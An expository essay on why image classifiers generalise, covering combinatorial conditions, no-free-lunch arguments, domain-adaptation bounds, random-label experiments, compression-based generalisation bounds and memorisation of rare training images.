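Combinations of ordinary conditions are a larger difficulty than individual rare conditions. Yuille and Liu imagine a computer program that draws a single object, with 13 settings for such things as the camera's position, the lighting and the object's texture. If each setting has 1,000 possible values, the program can draw 1,000¹³ = 10³⁹ different images. A person who saw 30 images a second would see about a billion in a year. Scenes with several objects multiply the number further, and Yuille and Liu conclude that a dataset covering such a range would have to be exponentially large.

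Partial hiding of an object, or *occlusion*, is enough by itself to cause a combinatorial explosion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, marked 39 kinds of car part, such as wheels and headlights, on photographs. If each part can be visible or hidden, there are 2³⁹ patterns, or about 550 billion. If any of N different things can cover each of P parts, there are (N + 1)^P patterns. (The paper gives the order of growth as P^N, apparently with the two numbers swapped.) Many of these patterns can't occur, since a lamp post that hides a headlight usually hides its neighbours too, but plenty remain.

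A coarser grid makes the argument easier to check. Divide pictures of cars by 36 directions around the car, 5 camera heights, 10 distances, 10 kinds of lighting, 8 kinds of weather, 20 patterns of occlusion, 1,000 models and 12 colours. The number of cells is

36 × 5 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 20 × 1,000 × 12 ≈ 35 billion,

which is some 27,000 times the number of training images in ImageNet, most of which don't show cars anyway.

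A lookup table, meaning a classifier that can only handle cells it has seen an example from, would fail on most new photographs of cars. On a grid this fine, most of them fall into cells with no training image, even though some cells are much more common than others. ResNet-50 gets about 81% of ordinary held-out photographs right, so it can't be working as a lookup table and must carry something over from one cell to another.

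The grid has 35 billion cells but only 36 + 5 + 10 + 10 + 8 + 20 + 1,000 + 12 = 1,101 separate levels. Suppose a learner gives each level one number and adds up the eight numbers that apply to a picture. It then has only 1,101 numbers to learn, and with those it can deal with any cell. If some factors affect each other, it also needs to see certain levels together, but still far fewer combinations than there are cells.

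| What the training images must show | Number | Relative to ImageNet's training images |
|---|---|---|
| Every level of every factor | 1,101 | 0.0009 times |
| Every pair of levels from two factors | 105,036 | 0.08 times |
| Every triple of levels from three factors | 4.1 million | 3.2 times |
| Every full combination | 35 billion | 27,000 times |

One picture shows 28 pairs and 56 triples at once, so a well-chosen set of images could be smaller than the number of triples suggests. Some factors do interact. Fog hides a distant car much more than a near one, so no single number can describe the effect of fog at every distance. This interaction involves only 8 × 10 = 80 pairs of weather and distance, and none of them needs to be learned separately for each of the 12 colours.

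The pessimistic conclusion therefore requires both a huge number of combinations and a learner that fails to separate the factors. Yuille and Liu thought the networks of 2018 were likely to fail in this way. They cite work on CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to block bots. Models that assemble letters from parts and treat their shape separately from their appearance did well on these, while deep networks did much worse.

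Wang and colleagues found something similar with vehicles. They trained a deep network and a simpler voting model on images of unobstructed vehicles. In the voting model, each detected piece votes for the part it belongs to. When other objects covered much of the vehicle, the voting model was better at finding its parts. They also pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle, and a deep network classified the monkey as a human and the guitar as a bird. The network had learned to recognise monkeys, guitars and jungles, but its training images presumably didn't show them together. One pasted photograph and two older comparisons are weak evidence about current networks, and tests of compositional generalisation address the question more systematically.

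A learner that separates factors perfectly still has a gap if an entire level of a factor is missing from the training data. If no training image shows snow, the number for snow stays at its starting value, and adding images with more colours or models of car won't change it.

### No free lunch, and simplicity as a prior

A more abstract argument for pessimism would apply even to a learner that separates factors. Suppose there are four images and we know the labels of three. Those three labels don't logically determine whether the fourth image is a car. There are 16 ways to label four images, and if we average over all of them, every learner gets the unseen image right half the time. David Wolpert's *no-free-lunch theorem* of 1996 generalizes this result. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling images as "car" or "no car", every learning method labels exactly 50% of unseen images correctly.

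Goldblum and colleagues reply that the average is over the wrong collection of problems. Almost all possible labellings have no pattern. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of them can be shortened by k bits or more, so the chance that a random labelling can be shortened by at least 30 bits is at most about one in 500 million. They trained small image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, compressed the weights, and counted everything needed to recover the labels, including the program for decompressing the weights. The total was far shorter than the plain list of labels, so real labels are nothing like a random draw from all possible labellings.

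They also prove their own version of the theorem. If n labels are drawn at random from C classes, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2/n) · (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c).

The first term, ln C, is the cross-entropy of blind guessing. To do noticeably better on patternless labels, a classifier needs a description comparable in length to the labels. Learning is hopeless in this case because patternless labels, unlike real labels, are incompressible.

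They also argue that neural networks tend toward simple patterns across different subjects. To test this, they took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained networks designed for photographs on the pictures. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the networks' built-in assumptions about photographs didn't help. The networks still predicted new rows well, and limits on their error computed from their compressed size came close to the measured error. The tendency is present even before training, as language models with random weights produced repetitive sequences much more often than a fair coin would.

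We can reasonably fill in empty cells by assuming that the simplest pattern that fits the known cells continues into the unknown ones. This assumption seems to work on real data in many fields. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem assumes that all labellings are equally likely.

But overcoming it doesn't help much with fog. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish problems on which a learner generalises poorly from out-of-distribution images on which a trained model fails. A preference for simplicity also selects the rule "water means fish" in a collection where that rule happens to work. In the bit count above, that preference is why an ideal compressor leaves out the fog rule.

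The preference weakens as evidence accumulates. In one experiment, they combined the answers of a small network that does well on CIFAR with those of a large one that does better on ImageNet, and penalised reliance on the large one. The mixture did about as well as the better of the two on each kind of dataset. For a rare condition, though, the relevant evidence is the images that show it, and even a very large dataset may contain very few of them.

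### Whether new images lie between the old ones

Yuille and Liu claim that deep networks interpolate between training patterns and can't extrapolate much beyond them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, treat this as a literal claim about geometry and argue that it's wrong. An image made of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. The *convex hull* of the training set contains every weighted average of training images, using non-negative weights that add up to one. By their definition, a network interpolates if the new image is inside this hull and extrapolates if it is outside.

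In high dimensions, nearly all new points fall outside the convex hull of the earlier ones. For points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, a theorem shows that as d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier points goes to zero if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to one if N is above it. This threshold is about 11 trillion points for d = 100, and an ImageNet image at the usual input size has d = 150,528.

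A ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) summarises each image internally in 512 numbers. Balestriero and colleagues took random selections of these numbers and measured how many ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20 and only 1% with 30. An image inside the hull in all 512 dimensions would also be inside it for any 30 of them, so practically no test images are inside the full hull. The network still classifies most of them correctly, so being outside the hull does not imply that it will fail.

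A network can also fail on images inside the hull. If the training set includes a clear photograph of a car and a plain grey picture, every blend of the two is in the hull by definition. A mostly grey blend looks roughly like a car in fog, and a network can easily misclassify it.

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) argues in reply that images only appear to have many dimensions and often lie in a space with far fewer, the *intrinsic manifold*. If training points sit every ten degrees around a circle, a new point at 45 degrees lies between its neighbours at 40 and 50 degrees along the circle. But it is just outside the hull, because the hull's sides are straight. Photographs taken while walking around a parked car form a closed curve of this kind, in a space with many more dimensions.

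Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated the objection and showed that even data from a one-dimensional curve usually fall outside the hull if the curve bends through many dimensions. That is correct, but it concerns only the hull. People usually use "interpolation" to mean that a new image resembles the training images in the respects that matter, such as viewpoint or lighting. The hull calculation refutes the literal version of Yuille and Liu's claim but not this looser one. However, the looser version requires someone to specify which respects matter and how to measure distance along them.

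### A bound for a changed distribution

For a classifier, a natural measure of distance would ignore every difference that can't affect its answers. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use such a measure to extend the guarantees of learning theory to a changed distribution. The training images come from a *source* S and the images in use from a *target* T, and the labels are of the yes-or-no kind. H is the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from. For every classifier h in H,

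error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The error on S is what training and ordinary testing deal with, and the Occam bound can limit it.

The *divergence* d(S, T) measures how much the source and target images differ in ways that affect the classifiers in H. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of the source images and some fraction of the target images. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of classifiers. If the target images differ only in having a slightly different camera tint, and the tint doesn't change the output of any classifier in H, the divergence is zero.

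Estimating the divergence requires no labels. One can estimate a closely related version by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on S and T that any single classifier in H achieves. It is small if one classifier can do well under both conditions. When λ is large, good performance on the source is no reason to expect good performance on the target.

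The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the best compromise.

1. If h is wrong about a target image, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two disagree. So the error of h on T is at most the error of h* on T plus their rate of disagreement on T.
2. By the definition of the divergence, the rate of disagreement on T is at most the rate on S plus ½ d(S, T).
3. If they disagree about a source image, at least one of them is wrong about it. So the rate of disagreement on S is at most the error of h on S plus the error of h* on S.

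Adding these up gives the bound, since the two errors of h* sum to λ.

In the fog example, S has 0.1% fog and T has 30%. If the clear images are otherwise the same in both, and so are the fog images, then the rate at which any two classifiers disagree changes by at most 29.9 percentage points between S and T. The change is that large if they disagree on every fog image and no clear ones. If some classifier in H is also wrong on only 2% of images in either weather, λ is at most 4%. The bound is then 2.06% + 29.9% + 4% ≈ 36%, which is loose compared with the real error of 19.4% but still informative. If the car drives only in fog, the divergence term rises to 99.9%, so the bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out.

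The version for finite samples adds a further term,

4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m),

where m is the number of unlabelled images from each distribution. The *VC dimension* v is the largest number of images that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For a large network this term ruins the bound. If v were as large as the number of weights in ResNet-50, then 1.28 million images from each distribution would give a value of about 97. The formula is therefore useful for understanding what adaptation depends on, and much less so for certifying a particular network.

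A different bound uses ratios. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, defines the *weight ratio* C as the smallest value of (probability under S)/(probability under T) over all images that can occur in T. Then

error on T ≤ (error on S)/C.

When fog goes from 0.1% to 30%, C is 1/300. The result is vacuous for a classifier with an average error of 2.06%, but an average error of 0.01% would guarantee an error of at most 3% in the foggier place. The bound based on divergence could never go below 29.9% there. A little fog in the training set can therefore be enough for a learner that gets almost everything right, though Ben-David notes that this doesn't help when ambiguous labels keep the error from getting that low. If the source has no fog, C is zero and there is no guarantee.

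He also presents a method that needs no target images for training. It gives each target image the label of the most similar source image. Its error is guaranteed to stay within a limit if C is above zero, each image has the same label in both distributions, and the boundaries between classes run through regions where images are scarce. However, part of that limit shrinks only as m^(−1/(d+1)), where m is the number of source images and d is the number of dimensions. With 30 dimensions, halving that part takes about two billion times as many source images.

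The divergence depends on what the classifier responds to, so training a network to represent clear and foggy images alike can reduce it. However, *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that the label must still be predictable from the representation, and a network that discards whatever distinguishes fog from clear weather may also discard what distinguishes a car from an empty road.

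### What photographs without labels can't settle

Images of fog are cheap to record but expensive to label. A learner with labelled clear images and many unlabelled fog images can estimate the divergence, but not λ, which depends on the labels in fog. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that no algorithm can, in general, do without knowing λ.

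They examine *covariate shift*, the seemingly very strong assumption that only the mix of images changes, so any given image has the same label in both distributions. They show that covariate shift isn't enough to guarantee success when combined with only a small divergence or only a small λ. When the divergence and λ are both small, the earlier bound already guarantees success without assuming covariate shift.

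Their simplest example uses closely spaced points on a line, numbered in order, in place of images. The source consists of the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target consists of the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. The classifiers can only cut the line in one place, and any cut leaves nearly the same share of each set on either side, so the divergence is tiny. No point has two different labels, so covariate shift holds. Yet a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on almost the entire target. Covariate shift does not help here because the source and the target have no points in common, as is normally the case with photographs.

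The proof of the theorems compares two cases with the same labelled source images and the same unlabelled target images. The correct label for every target image is 1 in one case and 0 in the other. The learner cannot distinguish the cases because it receives the same data in both. Any classifier it produces has target error rates that add up to 100% across the two cases, so at least one of those rates is 50% or higher, no matter how many source or unlabelled target images the learner receives.

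A popular remedy is to reweight the training set so that images resembling the target count for more. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show that this can either help or harm a classifier. In their example, the source data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 up to 0.97, label 0 from there to 0.99, and label 1 again above 0.99. The classifiers can switch only once, from 1 to 0. Ordinary training puts the switch at 0.97 and accepts an error of 1%. If the target is the stretch above 0.99, that classifier is wrong about all of it, and reweighting corrects this completely. But the learner would see the same data if the target labels were 0, which would violate the covariate shift assumption. Ordinary training would then be right about the whole target, and reweighting would make the classifier wrong about all of it.

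Even under stronger assumptions, the number of images a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible images grows. Ben-David and Urner prove this in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* for cases where the source and target are closely related and the learner knows a small set of rules that includes a perfect one for the target. In the version that Ben-David presents, no image is more than twice as likely in the target as in the source. For some sets of rules, an algorithm still needs at least √(0.8 × number of possible images) images, counting both labelled and unlabelled ones, to get the error below 5% with 95% reliability. That minimum is about 166,000 for the grid of car pictures, which is fewer than ImageNet contains, and about 3 × 10¹⁹ for Yuille and Liu's 10³⁹ images.

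These are all worst-case results, and real weather need not be the worst case. Fog lowers contrast and hides distant objects, but it doesn't swap the labels of cars and empty roads. Someone who knows this can rule out the second of the two worlds, for example by also training on labelled clear photographs with artificial fog added. This relies on an assumption about fog from outside the data, which will be wrong wherever real fog differs from artificial fog, as it may when headlights light it up at night. Checking the assumption requires some labelled images of real fog.

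## How many bits trained classifiers need, as measured

The Occam bound is useful only if someone finds a short description of a trained network. Finding one became urgent after an experiment ruled out several simpler explanations of why networks generalise.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained ordinary image networks on the result. Random labels have nothing to do with the pictures, so one would expect training to stall. Instead, a small version of the Inception network got all 50,000 labels right, with the same settings as for the real labels and only a modest increase in training time. They repeated the test on ImageNet with the larger Inception V3. These are their results without weight decay or other measures against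 overfitting:

| Dataset and labels | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, real labels | 100% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet, real labels | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.2% | 0.1% |

The ImageNet network memorised 95% of more than a million random labels, which is remarkable, and Zhang and colleagues thought some tuning would bring it to 100%.

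The two CIFAR-10 rows have the same architecture, images and training procedure, but the generalisation gap is 14 percentage points in one and 90 in the other. No explanation of the gap based only on those three things can be right, which excludes several standard ones. *Rademacher complexity*, for instance, measures how well a class of networks can fit random labels. The experiment suggests that its value is close to the maximum, which makes the resulting limit on the gap vacuous. *Uniform stability* measures how much any single example can change the outcome of training, but it does not depend on the labels.

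Measures against overfitting don't explain the difference either. Inception V3 classified 77.8% of new ImageNet images correctly with all of them switched on and 59.8% with none, which is still about 600 times the rate of guessing. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n images of d numbers each. For ImageNet at the usual input size, that is 2.7 million weights, about a ninth of what ResNet-50 has.

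Unlike these measures, description length depends on the labels. Blier and Ollivier calculate that, with probability above 99.9%, no code can save more than 11 of the 166,096 bits in a plain list of random CIFAR-10 labels. A network that reproduces all the random labels must therefore have a description about as long as the list, or 3.3 bits per image. The Occam bound then limits the gap to 107 percentage points, which is vacuous. The real gap is 90 points, so no valid bound could be lower than that. A network trained on real labels might have a much shorter description, but this has to be measured.

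### What the labels cost under different codes

Blier and Ollivier compared several codes on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, which has 60,000 small training images of handwritten digits. The table gives the length of Alice's message in thousands of bits, including whatever Bob needs to know about the model.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of labels | 199 | 166 | 10% |
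| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random subspace | over 9.3 | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The two-part figures are minimums because they come from other people's published networks and count only the weights, not the corrections. (For the variational code, the text of the paper gives slightly different figures from its table, such as 24.1 for MNIST.)

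The *variational code* is a modern form of Hinton and van Camp's method. It describes each weight by a bell curve whose width indicates how precisely the weight matters, and training directly minimises the total message length. It beats the plain list and handles random labels sensibly. On MNIST with random labels, the weights ended up containing no information and the message was as long as the plain list, whereas ordinary training of the same network memorises the labels. But on the real CIFAR-10 labels, the shortest variational messages came from small networks that misclassified about a third of images. Someone who had only this code might have concluded that good classifiers don't compress their labels.

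The prequential code, by contrast, needs only 0.9 bits per CIFAR-10 label instead of 3.3, and about 0.07 bits per MNIST label, with networks that classify well. Alice sends no bits to specify the weights precisely, and a network trained on the first few thousand digits usually gives the correct labels of the rest high probability, so they take few bits to encode. The code can also use ordinary training methods, which work better than variational ones.

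This is only a partial explanation. Blier and Ollivier call the variational code's failure an open problem, since the code produces long messages even though its training is supposed to minimise message length. The textbook theory doesn't predict the gap between the codes either. Under its assumptions, both two-part and prequential messages exceed the unavoidable minimum by about ½ d log₂ n bits, for d weights and n images. With ten million weights and 50,000 images, that would be 78 million bits. Deep networks usually satisfy none of these assumptions, and the best prequential message took only 45,300 bits in total.

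The prequential code is inefficient early on. The best CIFAR-10 network did worse than guessing until it had seen about 1,000 labels, and the whole message became shorter than the plain list only after about 5,000. By the end, the message was 27% as long as the list. So these classifiers compress their labels, even when the message includes everything Bob needs to rebuild the network.

### Pruning and rounding an ImageNet network

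The length of the prequential message can't be used directly in the Occam bound, because the message doesn't describe the network in a code that someone could write down beforehand. To get a guarantee, Zhou and colleagues instead compressed the network's weights. They chose a half-width version of MobileNet, a network designed for phones, because networks such as AlexNet were too large for their method to give a useful result.

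Setting two-thirds of the weights to zero (*pruning*) and rounding the others to shared values (*quantisation*) reduced the network's file from 5.93 MiB to 452 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). The network's tolerance to noise saved another 102 KiB, leaving 350 KiB. This is 2.2 bits per training image, compared with 10 bits for each ImageNet label. So at least one ImageNet classifier meets Hinton and van Camp's condition that the weights should contain less information than the labels, though perhaps not *much* less.

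With noise added to its weights, this network misclassified 35% of the training images. The simple version of the bound allows a gap of 88 percentage points for a 350 KiB description, so the limit on the error would be 123%. Zhou and colleagues used a sharper inequality by Olivier Catoni, better suited to long descriptions, and proved with 95% confidence that the error on new images is at most 96.5%. This was the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, but it is only slightly below the 99.9% error of guessing and far above the pruned network's measured error of about 40%.

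They say their bounds are far from tight. They estimate that a network with 10% error on the training images and 30% on new ones would get a sharp guarantee if someone could compress it to 30 KiB.

They also pruned networks trained on CIFAR-10 with some or all of the labels randomised. Every network could lose half its weights with practically no effect on its training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. Being able to discard half the weights is therefore no sign that a network has learned anything general. Only with heavier pruning did the networks trained on more random labels lose accuracy sooner. (Training accuracy is an average, so it can also hide damage to rare kinds of image.)

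### Training fewer numbers in the first place

Lotfi and colleagues obtained much shorter descriptions by restricting training from the start. An ordinary network has D weights that can all move independently. They fix random starting weights θ₀ and a random table P with D rows and d columns, where d is much smaller than D, and train only the d numbers w in

θ = θ₀ + Pw.

Bob can recreate θ₀ and P from the random number generator's starting number, so Alice only has to describe w. Training also selects L permitted values and rounds each number in w to one of them, and the more common values get shorter codewords. If each number then takes H bits on average, the description is about

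d × H + L × (16 + log₂ d) bits.

For example, with 10,000 trained numbers at 2 bits each and ten permitted values, the total is about 20,300 bits, or 2.5 KB. The total is the same whether the network has a million weights or a hundred million. An easy dataset needs fewer trained numbers (a smaller d) than a hard one. Trying several settings adds only a few bits to the description.

The table shows the highest error that the resulting guarantees allow on new images.

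| Dataset | Prior fixed before seeing any training data | Prior fitted to part of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The best ImageNet network's description takes 46.3 KB, about an eighth of the size that Zhou and colleagues reached, yet the guarantee is only three points better. (The paper's text gives the guarantee as 94.1% instead of 93.5%.) A description of this size limits the gap between training and test error to about 32 points. By this arithmetic, the compressed network gets more than 60% of its own training images wrong, so the guarantee is valid but applies to a classifier too inaccurate to be useful.

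Lotfi and colleagues also started with a network pretrained on ImageNet and described only the changes needed for CIFAR-10, which lowered the upper bound on error from 58.2% to 35.1%. This helps explain why pretraining is useful, but not how the network learned anything from ImageNet in the first place.

The bounds in the right-hand column of the table look far better, but Lotfi and colleagues warn that they mostly restate the result of a held-out test. They train an ordinary network on one part of the training data, then let the procedure describe any changes that improve it on the other part. The procedure nearly always chose almost no changes, because the network had already learned what it needed. Such a bound can be good for certifying a classifier, but it doesn't measure how compressible the learned weights are.

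### Breaking the pictures and the labels

A better reason to take the bounds in the left-hand column seriously is that they get worse when the structure of the data is destroyed. Lotfi and colleagues compared two networks with 500,000 weights each. One was a convolutional network, which scans the picture with small filters and so has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. The other was a *multilayer perceptron*, which connects every pixel to every unit of its first layer and has no such assumption built in.

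On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network had a shorter description and a better guarantee than the perceptron. Shuffling the pixels made the network much less compressible and its guarantee worse than the perceptron's. The perceptron was unaffected because it does not rely on the arrangement of pixels.

With shuffled labels, the limit on the error was 100% for both networks at every setting. Neither network could fit the labels with few trained parameters, and with enough parameters to fit them, the description became longer than the data. So the measure separates the two cases in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which the older measures couldn't do.

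They also found that the guarantees hardly depend on the noise from training on small random batches of images. A popular theory holds that networks generalise because this noise steers training towards good solutions. On CIFAR-10, the best guarantee for a ResNet-18 was 74.7% with random batches and 75.3% when every step used the whole training set, so the noise may still help a little.

### Unmodified networks, and regret as a predictor

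In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) claim to avoid compression. They divide the space of possible images into regions and count the training images in each. From these counts and the training error, they calculate an upper limit on the original network's error. They report non-vacuous limits for 30 ImageNet networks with up to 600 million weights. For a large vision transformer with a validation error of 20%, the limit is 30%.

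That would be a large improvement on 93.5%, but there is reason for caution. In Than and Phan's formula, the allowance for the gap depends on the number of images in each region but not on the network, so it would be the same for a network trained on random labels with the same images and regions. Zhang and colleagues' Inception V3 had an error of about 5% on randomly labelled training images and 99.9% on new ones. To cover that case, the allowance would have to be about 95 points, which would make the limit nearly useless for every other network too. Unless the theorem's conditions exclude this case, the claim can't be right as it stands.

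Yang and colleagues (2026) measured many more networks than the earlier studies, though their results don't give a usable guarantee. They computed the prequential regret of 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, and its correlation with the generalisation gap was above 0.9 on both. For predicting which of several networks has the largest gap, this is far more useful than a limit of 93.5%.

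It is less clear that the correlation explains anything. Most of the regret comes from labels the partly trained network hadn't yet seen, so the regret is roughly a running total of held-out losses as the training set grows. Blier and Ollivier say the prequential code works well because the model generalises at each stage. Some correlation with the final gap is therefore built in. Unlike an ordinary validation score, the regret has a theoretical link to the description length of the weights, but a high correlation alone can't show that short descriptions *cause* good generalisation.

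### Whether a short code explains anything

Critics accept the inequalities but doubt that they explain why networks generalise. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that people use "simple" to mean two different things. In classical learning theory, it describes a class of models that can't fit arbitrary data, and theorems link this property to a small generalisation gap. In recent work on neural networks, it often describes a single trained model, and the three authors know of no comparable theorem.

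They first argue that no model is short or long in itself, because its length depends on the code. Alice and Bob could agree in advance on a list of ten networks with random weights. Each network would then have a codeword of about four bits, and the Occam bound would apply to it, although nobody would call the networks simple. The bound holds because there can't be many short codewords, whatever networks they stand for.

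Counting parameters is even less reliable. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the family of curves sin(αx), which has one adjustable number but unlimited capacity to fit data. Counting bits works better here, because fitting more points requires writing α to more digits.

The critics direct their second argument at Zhou and colleagues and Lotfi and colleagues by name. A compression bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this to how much structure real datasets have. The critics respond that this assumption itself needs explaining, and that calling it Occam's razor makes it look better supported than it is.

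I think the defenders have a good answer to the first argument but only a partial answer to the second. The dependence on the code is real but limited. You can design a code that makes any particular network short, but no code can do this for more than a small fraction of all networks, and you have to choose it before seeing the data. Lotfi and colleagues used the same method for real and shuffled labels, and got short descriptions only for the real ones. In that sense, they measured the network's compressibility rather than assuming it. The measurement doesn't explain why such short rules can match photographs to their labels, or why ordinary training should find them.

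The measures also sometimes favour models that generalise worse. Lotfi and colleagues admit that their bounds favour networks with fewer weights, although larger ones tend to generalise better in practice. The overall size of the weights, another popular measure of simplicity, had a similar problem in a test by Zhang and colleagues. When they fitted MNIST with a much simpler kind of model, preprocessing the images halved the test error but raised the size measure from about 220 to 390.

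A long description doesn't imply a large error either. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out that low complexity can be sufficient for generalisation on a given problem but isn't necessary. For example, reversing a good classifier's answers on a long, patternless list of pictures that almost never occur adds roughly the length of the list to its description but barely changes its error rate.

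Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that the simple patterns may come partly from how people collect and organise data. The rule "water means fish" in Caltech101 is an obvious example. Of their suggestions, this is the most relevant to the argument about missed cars.

None of these measurements tests classifiers on a shifted distribution. The guarantees all rely on the i.i.d. assumption, and each new block of labels in a prequential code comes from the same dataset as the earlier blocks. Even in their experiment with shuffled pixels, Zhang and colleagues applied the same fixed shuffle to the training and test images.

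## Which training images leave a trace in the weights

ResNet-50's weights are far too small to hold a copy of every ImageNet picture, but they may still contain traces of some. One test for a trace is whether the network gets a picture's label right only because that picture was in the training set. Another is whether the picture can be reconstructed from the weights. Ordinary classifiers memorise the labels of many individual pictures, but reconstruction has worked mainly for small networks trained on at most a few thousand images.

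### Why it pays to memorise rare examples

A class such as "bird" contains many subtypes, including different species and birds seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subtypes are common and many are rare, so the distribution has a *long tail*. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) builds a theory on this long tail, in which a learner can't label a subtype reliably until it has seen an example. If the training set contains only one example of a subtype, the other images don't reveal its label, so the learner has to memorise it.

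Whether memorising a single example is worthwhile depends on how common its subtype is. With n training images, a subtype that makes up about 1/n of all images will often appear once, and memorising that example helps with about 1/n of future images. An outlier that resembles no future image also appears once, but memorising it doesn't help. Because the learner has only one example in each case, it can't distinguish the two, so it has to memorise the outliers as well to benefit from the rare subtypes.

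The theorem puts a price on refusing to do so:

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (number of single examples the learner gets wrong),

where the number is an average over training sets and

τ₁ = average of [α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / average of [α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Here α is the frequency of a subtype. The chance that a subtype appears exactly once is nα(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subtype that has appeared exactly once.

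Feldman considers 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 training images, where the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i (a *Zipf distribution*). About 17% of the images are then the only example of their subtype, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. Together, these subtypes make up 0.47 × 17% ≈ 8% of future images. With ten equally common classes, a guess is right one time in ten, so ignoring single examples raises a learner's error by about 7 percentage points. Even the best learner has an error of 15%, because the missing mass is about 17% and it can only guess on those images.

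The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If most labels in a dataset are correct, a learner given one strange picture labelled "bee" does best to treat the label as correct. But memorising a wrong label can do harm when many similar pictures have the right one.

The shortest description need not give the most accurate classifier, although the hopeful argument treats the two goals as one. Storing a single label in the weights takes about as many bits as sending it as a correction, so storing it doesn't shorten a two-part code. But in Feldman's model, a network that stores the label makes fewer errors on new images.

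The assumption that a learner must see each subtype is strong, because a network that separates colour from lighting could recognise a red car at night without having seen one. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far theoretical results of this kind apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a network handle new combinations of features.

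### Scoring every image with 2,000 networks

Feldman defines the *memorisation score* of a training image as

P(correct label | image in the training set) − P(correct label | image left out),

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. A score near 0 means that the other images are enough to get the label right. A score near 1 means that the network gets it right only after training on that very image. On average, the mean score over a training set equals the generalisation gap, because an image left out of training is effectively a new image. A large gap therefore implies that a network has memorised many labels.

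Measuring the score directly would mean leaving out each image in turn and retraining many times, which takes millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 images. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 2,000 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images. Any given image was in the training set of about 1,400 networks and missing from that of about 600, and the difference between the two groups' accuracy on it estimates its score. This method takes far fewer runs because every network contributes to the score of every image. They did the same with 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100.

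They also measured *influence*, which is how much including a training image raises accuracy on a particular test image. They counted a test image as dependent on a training image if both had the same label, the influence was at least 0.15, and the training image's memorisation score was at least 0.25.

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training images with a high memorisation score | 36% (0.25 or more) | 32% (0.3 or more) |
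| Test images that depend on at least one training image | 8.9% | 2.9% |
| Test images that depend on exactly one | 7.7% | 2.6% |

The networks largely memorised the labels of about 410,000 ImageNet images. Images with memorisation scores near 1 are atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled, and those with scores near 0 are ordinary. In MNIST, whose handwritten digits vary much less, only 0.3% of test images depended on a particular training image.

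Removing the 32% of ImageNet training images with high memorisation scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images therefore help accuracy more than average ones, as the theory requires, but the difference is modest. The effect is more striking for pairs of training and test images. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang removed only the training images on which some test image depended, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of the loss came from the 888 dependent test images, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

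Some of this benefit comes from flaws in the datasets. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and these mostly showed similar-looking objects in unrelated photographs. These pairs fit Feldman's theory that memorising one odd picture helps a model classify others like it.

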